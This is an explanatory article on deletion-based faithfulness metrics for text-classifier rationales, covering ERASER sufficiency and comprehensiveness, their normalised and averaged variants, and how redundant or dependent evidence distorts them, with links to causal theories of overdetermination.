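# Redundant Evidence in Explanations: Random Ablation and the Limits of Deletion-Based Faithfulness Metrics

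## Rationales and what it means for one to be faithful

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes, such as positive and negative film reviews or abusive and acceptable comments. Most accurate classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can tell why one classified a particular review as negative by reading its millions of learned numbers. A common remedy is to highlight a few words of the text as the reason. Researchers then check the highlighting by deleting those words, rerunning the classifier and measuring how much its output changes. This check is common and takes little computation, but it can mislead when a text makes the same point more than once.

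Take a made-up review: "A dull film. The acting is terrible, and I would not recommend it to my sister." The classifier splits the text into tokens (words, word fragments or punctuation marks) and converts each token into a list of numbers. The network combines these lists into one score per class, and a last step rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the probabilities are 0.97 for negative and 0.03 for positive, the classifier predicts "negative" with a confidence of 0.97.

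A rationale is a subset of the input's tokens offered as the evidence for the model's prediction. "Dull" and "terrible" would be an obvious choice here. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, write a rationale as a string of digits, with a 1 for each token that belongs to it and a 0 for each token that doesn't. This notation is useful because it splits any input into two shorter texts, the rationale and everything else, and deletion tests run the classifier on one or the other.

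### Where rationales come from

Some rationales come from people. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had annotators highlight the words and phrases in film reviews that would persuade someone to see the film or to skip it. Annotators were told to highlight enough to make a convincing case, but not to reread a paragraph to look for more. One author marked up 1,800 reviews, with an average of 8.55 highlighted phrases in each. On a smaller set, four annotators' individual averages ranged from about 5 phrases per review to about 11. A human rationale is therefore one person's selection, and it may well leave out evidence that the same person would have accepted on a second reading.

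Other rationales come from attribution, which gives every token a score for how much it mattered. Some attribution methods use gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a tiny change in each part of the input. Another, LIME, runs the model on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple, readable model to the results. Attention weights, which a network computes when it combines tokens, have also served as attributions. However, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) warn in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that give rationales, that these weights do not in general explain predictions faithfully. As Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, the usual way to turn scores into a rationale is to keep the *k* highest-scoring tokens. Whoever runs the test chooses *k*.

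A third approach builds the rationale into the model. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained two networks together: a generator that picks words out of the text, and an encoder that makes the prediction from those words only. Training used no human rationales, and it penalised wrong predictions, long selections and selections scattered in isolated words. In one beer review with a five-star rating for looks, the phrase to pick out was "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Across the test reviews, the better version of the generator selected 14% of the text for a beer's appearance, and about 96% of the selected words were in sentences that people had labelled as being about appearance.

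### Faithful and plausible explanations

The beer result shows that the selected words look right to people, but not that they account for the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that much of the literature conflates the two. They call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction.

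An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. Suppose that most reviews in the training data that mention a relative happened to be negative, and that the classifier's 0.97 came almost entirely from the word "sister". The rationale "dull, terrible" would then be plausible but unfaithful, and readers would go on believing that the classifier relies on reviewers' opinions of the films. The rationale "sister" would look absurd, but it would be faithful and much more useful to a developer, who could then fix the training data.

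An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected what the model had used. In their more worrying case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome there, because nothing about it would make the judge doubt it.

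In consumer lending, US law requires explanations to be faithful even when that makes them less plausible. A lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation published by the federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), in *Comment for 1002.9*, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must also give the real reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant cannot see what that has to do with repaying a loan. Shanklin and colleagues trace this requirement partly to the fight against discrimination, because a lender free to state any innocuous reason could hide a refusal based on a protected characteristic. The CFPB withdrew its guidance on applying the duty to complex algorithms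 in 2025, but the duty remains in force after that withdrawal and a 2026 revision of the regulation.

Lenders who use machine learning therefore need a way to tell whether their explanation software names the right factors. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) used tools from seven companies, along with open-source tools, to explain the same set of credit models. Some tools identified relevant information about the models' behaviour, but none was best on every task, so a lender needs evidence to choose between them. A clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant signs has much the same problem.

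### Testing by deletion

Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has a list of what the model used. For most machine-learning tasks, researchers can collect correct answers from people and count how often the system matches them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this cannot work for faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to mark its true reasons would not need an explanation. Comparing a model's rationales with human ones measures plausibility instead. The comparison is especially misleading when the model has made a mistake, because a person can mark the evidence for the correct answer, but the explanation needs to show the model's evidence for the wrong one.

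Researchers can change the input and observe the output without having a view on how the model ought to reason. If the prediction was based on the rationale, removing the rationale should affect the output.

The idea goes back at least to Zaidan and colleagues, who used it for training. They made "contrast examples" by removing highlighted phrases from copies of each marked-up review. They reasoned that a correct model should be less sure of the class once some of the evidence was gone, so they trained a simple classifier with the added requirement that the original score higher than its contrast copies by a set margin. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. They used human rationales to teach the model what to rely on, whereas a deletion test makes the same comparison on a trained model to find out what it relies on.

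The same authors also trained classifiers on reviews with some of the text removed. A classifier trained without the highlighted phrases did much worse on the test reviews, and one trained on only the highlighted phrases did even worse. Most of the strong evidence was apparently in the highlighted phrases, but a good deal of usable evidence was elsewhere in the reviews.

Lei and colleagues added the opposite operation, keeping the rationale and discarding the rest. Their encoder had to reach nearly the same prediction from the selected words as from the full text. Since the encoder sees only the selected words, DeYoung and colleagues describe explanations of this type as faithful by construction. However, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, found a problem with this approach. Suppose a generator selects the first word of every negative review and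 the last word of every positive one. The encoder can tell the class from which word it receives, so it predicts perfectly from a one-word rationale. But the word explains nothing, because the generator has already inferred the class from the full text and is passing it on in code.

If the generator is using a code, all the real evidence remains in the words it did not select. Yu and colleagues therefore added a third network that tries to predict the class from those words alone, and trained the generator to make that network fail while the main predictor succeeds. The unselected words must leave more uncertainty about the class than the rationale does, by at least a fixed amount. In a review of a beer that looked "like swamp water", the two-network method of Lei and colleagues selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow" and two instances of "no". The full three-network version selected "cloudy",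 "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

DeYoung and colleagues turned these two training conditions into scores for any rationale, whatever method produced it. Sufficiency measures how well the prediction holds when only the rationale is kept. Comprehensiveness measures how far the predicted class's probability falls when the rationale is deleted. They offered both as simple first attempts and called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

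The two scores are nonetheless still standard in 2026. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) applies them to hate-speech detection and separately compares the rationales with human ones to assess plausibility. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) uses them on a classifier of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and also reports that legal experts disagreed with the extracted rationales. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a coarser version that ignores probabilities and counts only whether the predicted class changes. Authors tend to make strong claims about what the scores show. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), which studies explanations given in a different language from the input, claims that comprehensiveness shows whether the cited evidence is "causally necessary" for the prediction.

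### When pieces of evidence overlap

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests of highlighted words rest on an assumption they call linearity, which is that some parts of an input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. They don't endorse this assumption. Language routinely violates it, because writers repeat themselves and words change one another's meaning.

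- Redundancy means that several pieces of evidence would each support the prediction alone, so any one of them can go without effect.
- Dependency means that several pieces of evidence support the prediction only together, so losing any one of them destroys the effect.
- Irrelevance means that a rationale contains tokens that do not affect the prediction.

In the made-up review, "dull" and "terrible" are redundant if either word alone would be enough for a confident "negative". A shorter review that read only "I would not recommend it" would show dependency, because "not" and "recommend" reveal little about the film separately. "Sister" is irrelevant if the classifier is sensible, and a rationale that included it would be longer than necessary. Neither score penalizes this extra length. Carton and colleagues note that even a rationale consisting of the whole text can score well on both.

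Redundancy causes problems when a rationale includes one piece of the evidence and leaves out another. Carton and colleagues give the example of an abusive Wikipedia comment in which the human rationale covered one personal attack and missed a second. Deleting the first attack hardly changed the classifier's output because the second was still there. One could naively conclude that the first attack played no part in the decision.

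The same patterns occur outside text, where they can affect which reasons a refused credit applicant is given. Shanklin and colleagues describe a credit model in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the applicant's risk score by 4 points, but only when they occur together. Because of this dependency, correcting either factor would remove all 4 points. A standard method that divides joint effects equally gives each factor 2 points, which ranks both below a record of late payments (3 points) and recent credit inquiries (2.5). A notice with room for two reasons would then omit the two factors whose correction would help the applicant most. They also consider a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so someone who tested the factors one at a time would conclude that neither contributed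 to the refusal.

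## How sufficiency and comprehensiveness are computed

ERASER, the benchmark from DeYoung and colleagues, consists of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each answer. The texts range from pairs of short sentences to medical trial reports averaging nearly 4,800 tokens. Computing sufficiency and comprehensiveness requires running the classifier on the full text, on the text without the rationale, and on the rationale alone.

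Let p(text) be the probability that the classifier gives to the class it predicted for the full text. This class stays fixed throughout, even if the classifier would predict a different one for a shortened text. ERASER's formulas are then simple subtractions:

- ERASER comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)
- ERASER sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

Both formulas measure a drop in probability. Deleting a good rationale should cause a large drop, so a high comprehensiveness score is good in ERASER. Keeping only the rationale should cause a small drop, so a high sufficiency score is bad.

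Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the classifier became more confident after the rationale was removed, which would be strange if the rationale was the real reason for its prediction. Negative sufficiency means that the classifier was more confident with the rationale alone than with the whole text, which is easier to explain. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) gives the example of a positive film-review snippet with the rationale "the greatest family-oriented", where the other words had presumably been pulling the classifier towards "negative".

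### Choosing how many tokens to keep

To turn attribution scores into a rationale, DeYoung and colleagues set the number of top tokens to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. That average is about 27% of the text in e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, about 9% in film reviews and just over 1% in medical reports. Using a single cutoff takes less compute than deleting tokens one by one, which needs a separate run of the classifier for each token.

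Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, point out two problems with this choice. Many datasets have no human rationales to average, and using a different cutoff for each dataset makes scores hard to compare across datasets.

ERASER therefore also has an averaged version of each score. It adapts a method from *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) for evaluating heatmaps, which colour the pixels of an image by their importance to a classifier. The method removes regions of the image in order of importance and tracks the change in the classifier's output. For text, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens as five rationales, score each one and average the results. The average is called the "area over the perturbation curve", or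 AOPC.

Suppose a classifier gives a made-up film review of 100 tokens a probability of 0.97 of being negative. An attribution method ranks the tokens, and the five cuts give these results:

| Top tokens | p after deleting them | Drop | p after keeping only them | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| 5% | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
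| 20% | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Average | | 0.23 | | 0.15 |

If human rationales in this dataset average 10 tokens, the single-cut scores come from the 10% row, where comprehensiveness is 0.20 and sufficiency is 0.10. The averaged scores are 0.23 and 0.15.

Zaman and Belinkov describe the procedure as averaging the scores of the five cuts, but ERASER's printed formula also includes a rationale with no tokens and divides by six. Deleting that empty rationale doesn't change the prediction, so comprehensiveness falls to 0.19. Keeping only that rationale leaves an empty text, and if the classifier gives that text a probability of 0.47, sufficiency rises to 0.21.

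Later papers have changed other parts of the calculation besides the divisor. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses the top one to five tokens for short texts and the top 1% to 5% for long ones. It also measures drops in log-probability, and these drops can be much larger than 1. Two papers can therefore both report an "AOPC" on different scales.

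### What ERASER found

DeYoung and colleagues report every result beside the score for randomly ordered tokens, averaged over ten runs. For e-SNLI, the classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. These were the averaged scores:

| Source of the token scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
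|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Gradients | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Attention | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random | 0.081 | 0.487 |

The classifier is the same in all four rows, so the differences come from how the tokens are ranked. Deleting LIME's top tokens lowered the probability by 0.437 on average, more than five times the drop from deleting random ones. Attention hardly beat random order on comprehensiveness and did worse than random on sufficiency. Lower sufficiency scores are better, so attention's 0.583, the highest in the table, is the worst result.

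Even LIME's sufficiency of 0.389 looks poor, but the short texts probably explain part of it. Carton and colleagues report that the average e-SNLI input is about 21 tokens long. At that length, the top 1% is less than one token and the top 5% is about one, which is too little text for any method to do well.

LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. It has some advantage on this metric because it also works by altering the text and observing the output. Attention was sometimes worse than random order, but on film reviews its sufficiency was 0.097, close to LIME's 0.093 and far better than the random score of 0.330. On the medical reports the classifier performed poorly, and comprehensiveness ranged only from −0.002 to 0.046, with random order at −0.001. DeYoung and colleagues observed more generally that the choice of ordering made little difference where a model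 did badly at its task. A low score may therefore reflect a classifier that responds little to any change in the text.

### The null difference and the normalised scores

Carton and colleagues began by putting both scores on a scale where higher is better:

- Sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(rationale alone))
- Comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without the rationale))

The "max" replaces negative drops with zero, which keeps both scores between 0 and 1. This discards any increase in the classifier's confidence after the change, but the authors found that it made little practical difference on their six datasets. In the example above, with the cut at 10 tokens, sufficiency becomes 0.90 and comprehensiveness stays at 0.20.

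These versions still have a serious flaw. In the Wikipedia comments, one of the six datasets, annotators highlighted only personal attacks, so a comment without an attack has an empty rationale. For one harmless comment ("makes sense. have a good one"), the empty rationale scored 0 for comprehensiveness. It scored a near-perfect 0.971 for sufficiency, but only because the classifier predicts "no attack" by default when the text is empty.

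To correct for the default, the authors measure how much the text as a whole changes the classifier's output. They call this the null difference:

- Null difference = max(0, p(full text) − p(empty text))

Both scores can then be expressed relative to it:

- Normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency of the rationale − sufficiency of an empty rationale) ÷ (1 − sufficiency of an empty rationale)
- Normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness of the rationale ÷ null difference

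Both results are limited to the range from 0 to 1. The denominator of the sufficiency formula equals the null difference, so when none of the limits applies, the formula simplifies to (p(rationale alone) − p(empty text)) ÷ (p(full text) − p(empty text)). Normalised sufficiency is thus the share of the text's effect that the rationale achieves alone, and normalised comprehensiveness is the share that disappears when the rationale is removed.

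In the film-review example, the predicted class has a probability of 0.47 on the empty text, so the null difference is 0.50. Normalised sufficiency is (0.87 − 0.47) ÷ 0.50 = 0.80, and normalised comprehensiveness is 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 0.40. The rationale alone therefore recovers 80% of the full text's effect, but deleting it removes only 40%.

With normalisation, an empty rationale gets a sufficiency of 0 whenever the text has some effect on the output. Normalisation greatly reduced the sufficiency of the "no attack" rationales for the Wikipedia comments, and the authors conclude that these rationales were barely more informative than nothing.

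Normalisation exaggerates scores when the null difference is small, because it divides by that difference. Carton and colleagues saw this with logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on short film-review snippets. The classifier often gave probabilities between 0.5 and 0.7, so the null differences were small and the normalised scores were very high. If the full and empty texts get the same probability, the formulas divide by zero and give no score.

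The result also depends on what counts as an empty input. Carton and colleagues delete all the words and keep only the special start and end markers that the model expects. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) adopts their normalisation for fairer comparisons across models and tasks, but uses a sequence of zeros as its empty input.

From here on, "sufficiency" and "comprehensiveness" mean the normalised scores, and higher is better for both. Results on any other scale carry the label "raw" or "ERASER".

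### Differences between models, classes and stages of training

Carton and colleagues scored the same human rationales with four classifiers. RoBERTa, a neural network already trained on a large amount of general text, was the most accurate. Yet on five of the six datasets, human rationales had lower raw sufficiency with RoBERTa than with either of two older methods, logistic regression and random forests. The raw scores therefore made human rationales look like better explanations of the weaker models. Normalisation corrected this pattern, except for the inflated scores for logistic regression on the snippets.

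The scores also differ between classes. In FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, deleting the evidence against a claim affected RoBERTa more than deleting the evidence for one. Normalisation closed this gap, so it seems to have come from the model's tendency to predict "supports" by default. Film reviews and MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, had a similar gap, but their rationales for the negative class remained more comprehensive after normalisation. A single average for a dataset hides such differences and can change just because the mix of classes changes.

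The scores also depend on how long the model is trained. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but its sufficiency and comprehensiveness kept changing in later passes, especially sufficiency on FEVER. On MultiRC, comprehensiveness peaked at a different point from accuracy. Most of the changes were modest, but the authors warn that they could decide a close comparison between two methods. It would be wise to repeat such a comparison on several trained copies of the model.

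None of these scores measures whether the prediction is correct. On MultiRC, human rationales had a raw sufficiency of 0.85, and RoBERTa was more accurate when given only the rationales than when given the full texts. On e-SNLI, the raw sufficiency was 0.77, and accuracy fell considerably with only the rationales. Confidence can drop because the rationale leaves out something useful, but also because it leaves out misleading context.

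Kamp and colleagues go further and treat ERASER sufficiency as a measure of what the words outside the rationale contribute, so a score near zero means that these words add nothing to the prediction. Across six datasets, the average score was positive for BERT, an older network related to RoBERTa, and negative overall for the newer ModernBERT. Both models were tested with the same human rationales, so the change of sign must come from how they use the surrounding words. Kamp and colleagues find it unclear what counts as a high or low score in absolute terms, and good scores did not predict that training on the rationales would improve a model.

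### Comparing averages across models

The null difference corrects for a model's default answer, but models differ in other ways that affect the averaged scores. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with toy models small enough to check by hand. Each takes four inputs and outputs 1 when all are on and 0 when all are off. The test switches the inputs off one at a time, records how far the output has fallen from 1 after each step, and averages the four drops.

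Suppose a model's output is the sum of contributions from four inputs: 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Switching off the inputs one by one, largest first, gives cumulative drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. For a second model with contributions of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the average is 0.90. Both orderings are perfectly faithful, and the second model scores better only because it relies on fewer inputs.

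Redundancy and dependency have an even larger effect. Suppose a model contributes 0.7 if either of its first two inputs is on, and 0.3 if either of the other two is on. Switching off any one input alone changes nothing, so the best ordering averages only 0.60. If the model instead needs both inputs of a pair to be on, switching off one removes that pair's whole contribution, and the possible averages run from 0.65 to 0.925. The worst ordering for the model with dependent inputs therefore scores higher than the best ordering for the model with redundant ones.

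Dividing by the null difference would not help here, since it equals 1 for all four models. Edin and colleagues propose a different correction, which uses the lowest and highest averages that any ordering could achieve for the given model and text:

- Normalized AOPC = (average − lowest possible average) ÷ (highest possible average − lowest possible average)

Finding the exact limits requires trying every ordering of the tokens, and a 12-token text has about 479 million orderings. For longer texts, the paper uses beam search, which builds up orderings one token at a time and keeps only the most promising few at each step.

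"Redundant Evidence in Explanations" tests the correction on twelve language models and eight attribution methods. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible average score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. On longer Yelp reviews, the correlation between the raw and corrected rankings of models by ERASER sufficiency was only 0.47, where 1 would mean an identical order. For rankings of attribution methods within each model, the correlation was 0.97. The size of the effect varied, and on one of the five datasets the correction did not change the ranking of models by sufficiency.

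Comparing attribution methods on one model thus seems reasonably safe without the correction, although the authors did not test enough models and tasks to rule out exceptions. It is not safe to compare different models this way, even if they differ only in the random seed used for training. The authors found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared models on raw averages, and they think some of the conclusions may need to be re-examined.

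The correction takes a lot of computation. With a beam of five orderings, a 512-token text took about ten minutes on a fast graphics processor. One dataset of news articles needed a beam of 1,000, possibly because the models relied on words that have an effect only in combination. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) uses a method that takes less computation. It averages normalised scores over three cuts and divides them by the scores of random rationales. This gives each model its own baseline but leaves its upper limit unknown.

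*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) still compares raw ERASER scores between models. It takes five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and compares their scores before and after removing attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. For Llama-3 on yes-or-no questions, removing one layer left accuracy at 82%, but LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.384 to 0.088 and its sufficiency worsened from 0.127 to 0.349. With four layers removed, comprehensiveness was back to 0.342 and sufficiency to 0.125.

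Tropeano and colleagues conclude that removing layers can make explanations less faithful, but note that a general loss of confidence lowers both scores. Removing a layer also produces a different model, with its own highest and lowest possible averages, so it is unclear from the raw scores whether the explanations got worse or those limits changed.

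## Why deleting a rationale once can miss redundant evidence

Edin and colleagues used toy models to show that redundancy distorts comparisons between models. It also causes problems when scoring a single rationale for a single model. A classifier that responds to only two words illustrates this.

### A classifier and two insults

Take a made-up comment of ten words. Two of them are insults, A and B, and the other eight have no influence on the classifier. Here are two classifiers that estimate the probability that the comment is abusive:

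- Model one gives 0.95 if A or B is present, and 0.05 otherwise.
- Model two gives 0.95 if A and B are both present, and 0.05 otherwise.

The insults are redundant for model one and dependent for model two. Both models give the full comment 0.95 and an empty one 0.05, so the null difference is 0.90.

Suppose the rationale is {A} and the classifier is model one. Keeping only A leaves the probability at 0.95, so sufficiency is (0.95 − 0.05) ÷ 0.90 = 1. Deleting A also leaves it at 0.95, because B is still there, so comprehensiveness is (0.95 − 0.95) ÷ 0.90 = 0. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

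| Model | Rationale | p, rationale alone | p, rationale deleted | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (either insult is enough) | {A} | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| One | {A, B} | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| One | The whole text | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| One | One irrelevant word | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Two (needs both insults) | {A, B} | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |

Insult A is enough to produce the prediction on its own, yet its comprehensiveness is 0, the same as an irrelevant word's. Insult B also scores 0, so testing the words one at a time would not identify anything in the comment that explains the prediction.

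The whole text scores as well as {A, B}, because padding a rationale with words that never affect the classifier cannot change either score.

The pair {A, B} also gets the same scores under both models, even though the comment's author would have to remove both insults to change model one's prediction but only one to change model two's.

The scores miss this difference because they depend on so few inputs. A ten-word comment has 1,024 possible selections of words, including the empty one. The two models' outputs differ on the 512 selections that contain exactly one insult. Scoring {A, B} uses only four selections (the full comment, the empty one, the pair, and the other eight words), and none of them contains exactly one insult. Random ablation does produce such inputs, because it removes random parts of the rationale.

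A classifier can behave like model one without an explicit "either insult is enough" rule. Many classifiers add up points for the words and convert the total into a probability. If the total starts at −3 and each insult adds 6, the standard logistic formula gives about 0.05 with no insults, 0.95 with one and 0.9999 with two. Both insults contribute equally to the total, but deleting either one lowers the probability by only about 0.05, which is its comprehensiveness.

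### Redundancy inside and outside the rationale

The two scores can reveal redundancy between the rationale and the rest of the text, as with {A}, but not redundancy within the rationale, as with {A, B}.

If each token added a fixed amount to the probability, sufficiency and comprehensiveness would be equal, since adding the rationale to an empty text would change the probability by as much as removing it from the full text. When sufficiency is higher, the rationale and the other words provide some of the same evidence. The film review in the previous section had a sufficiency of 0.80 and a comprehensiveness of 0.40. The rationale alone achieved 80% of the text's effect, and the other words achieved 60% without it. These shares add up to 140%, and the extra 40% is the difference between the two scores.

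When comprehensiveness is higher than sufficiency, the rationale depends on words outside it. Under model two, {A} has a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 1. Carton and colleagues give a real example from e-SNLI, in which a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying" down on it in the other. The human rationale, which consisted of those two verbs, had a raw sufficiency of 0.002 and a raw comprehensiveness of 0.999. The classifier's prediction therefore depended on the verbs, but the verbs alone gave it almost no support. Carton and colleagues attribute this to the classifier not having learned that the verbs conflict.

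An average over a dataset can hide both patterns. If half the texts have redundant evidence outside the rationale and the other half have dependent evidence there, the average scores may be equal even though the individual scores differ widely on every text. It therefore helps to compare the scores text by text.

Comparing these scores does not reveal redundancy inside the rationale, because both scores keep or delete the rationale as a block. Detecting it requires breaking up the rationale or computing interaction scores, which measure how much the joint effect of two tokens differs from the sum of their separate effects.

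### The "but for" test and overdetermination

Comprehensiveness is a graded version of a much older test for causes. Halpern (2015) explains in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that the law commonly counts one event as a cause of another if the second would not have happened but for the first. Deleting a word and rerunning the classifier applies this test to the word.

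The test has a well-known weakness with redundant causes. David Lewis, a philosopher who spent much of his career developing an account of causation based on what would have happened otherwise, calls it obvious in *Causation as Influence* (2004) that the simplest version "breaks down in cases of redundant causation". In these cases, two potential causes are present and either alone would have been followed by the effect, so the effect depends on neither. When the two have an equal claim to be the cause, this is usually called overdetermination. According to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), the term standardly covers causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to. Insult A fits this description under model one.

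Lewis thought it unclear whether to call each of two such events a cause or neither, though one could still call the combination a cause. He therefore set these cases aside as poor tests of a theory. He also thought them fairly rare, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), which gives the example of a victim whom several assassins shoot at once. However, Hitchcock (2007) reports that many authors regard overdetermination as a counterexample to the idea that effects must depend on their causes. Researchers who evaluate rationales cannot easily set such cases aside, because it is not unusual for an abusive comment to contain two insults.

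One redundant cause can override another. In one of Lewis's examples, a sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers must obey the higher rank if orders conflict, so they advance because of the major. They would still advance if either officer were silent, so only conflicting orders would show whom they obey. A classifier could likewise let insult A override the other insult. A might then be the whole reason for the prediction and still have a comprehensiveness of 0.

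One way to repair the test is to apply it under altered circumstances. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, describe two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a dry forest. In one scenario either match would burn down the forest, as in model one, and in the other both are needed, as in model two. To show that the first match is a cause when either would do, they suppose that the second arsonist never dropped one. The fire then depends on the first match. For model one, this means deleting B before testing A. Deleting B leaves the probability at 0.95, and then deleting A as well lowers it to 0.05, which shows that A matters.

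Their definition counts each match as a cause in both scenarios, so it doesn't distinguish redundancy from dependency. Halpern's later definition does, because it lets us hold other facts as they actually were but not change them. When we test one match alone, we can no longer suppose that the other was absent. If either match is enough, the two together are the cause and each is only "part of a cause". If both are needed, each is a cause by itself. Halpern considers this distinction arguably an advantage, but also sees a case for the earlier verdict that each match is a cause.

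Comprehensiveness agrees with Halpern's later definition if it is computed for every non-empty subset of the rationale. Under model one, it is 0 for {A}, 0 for {B} and 1 for {A, B}. Under model two, it is 1 for all three. A single score for {A, B} can't distinguish the models because they differ only when A or B is deleted alone.

*The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* describes a repair from legal scholarship, Richard Wright's proposal that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. A passes this test under model one because {A} is sufficient and removing A leaves the set insufficient. A also passes under model two because it is a necessary element of the sufficient set {A, B}. An irrelevant word fails under both models. These approaches disagree about whether A is a cause or part of one, but they all distinguish it from an irrelevant word, which a comprehensiveness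 of 0 does not.

The padded rationale also has a counterpart in this literature. As Lewis puts it, "A sufficient set remains sufficient if we add irrelevant rubbish." Halpern and Pearl exclude irrelevant additions by requiring a cause to be minimal. Without that requirement, lighting a match and sneezing would together count as the cause of a fire.

A similar rule would disqualify the whole text as a rationale but would not settle which rationale is best. Under model one, the smallest rationale with full sufficiency is a single insult, and the smallest with full comprehensiveness is the pair. Under model two, these are reversed. The shortest good rationale therefore depends on which score it has to satisfy.

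### When zero is the right score

The score of 0 for {A} is defensible because comprehensiveness is supposed to measure whether a rationale includes all the relevant evidence, and {A} leaves out B. On this view, the score correctly reflects that the rationale is incomplete, and the mistake is to read it as a measure of A's own importance.

The Wikipedia comment whose human rationale missed a second personal attack is a real example. The commenter swears at another editor over a deleted page about a festival, in two questions that each end with an insult. The rationale had a raw sufficiency of 1.0 and a raw comprehensiveness of 0.001, almost exactly the scores of {A} under model one. Carton and colleagues class this as a failure of the human rationale rather than of the metric, which seems fair because the annotators were told to identify every personal attack.

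Other rationales, such as those that Zaidan and colleagues collected for film reviews, were not meant to be complete. The rationales in FEVER are single continuous passages, which may omit other relevant text. In these datasets, a low comprehensiveness score is not evidence of bad annotation. Rationales can also score high when annotators weren't asked to mark all the evidence. With RoBERTa, the film reviews had the second-highest raw comprehensiveness of the six datasets that Carton and colleagues tested.

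Whether {A} deserves a poor score also depends on what the reader wants to know. An author who wants to make a comment acceptable needs to see every insult, so {A} deserves a poor score for that purpose. A moderator who only wants to check that the classifier had a good reason to flag the comment needs to see only one insult, so sufficiency is the more useful score.

Even when completeness is the goal, a comprehensiveness of 0 is a poor measure of how incomplete the rationale is. Suppose a comment contains ten insults and any one of them is enough for the classifier to make the same prediction. A rationale with nine of the insults would have a comprehensiveness of 0, as would a rationale with none, and adding the tenth would raise the score to 1.

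### Evidence left behind in fact-checking

The same problem affects recent work on language models that check facts. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) give a model a claim and a set of sentences. The model decides whether the sentences support the claim, refute it, or don't contain enough information, and cites its evidence. The researchers then delete the cited sentences and ask again, up to four times. They expect a model that relies on the evidence to switch to "not enough information" after the first deletion.

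The four older language models they tested often didn't. On FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B kept 56% of its initial accuracy after one round and 32% after four. Deng and colleagues conclude that such models rely more on facts memorised in training than on the evidence they receive.

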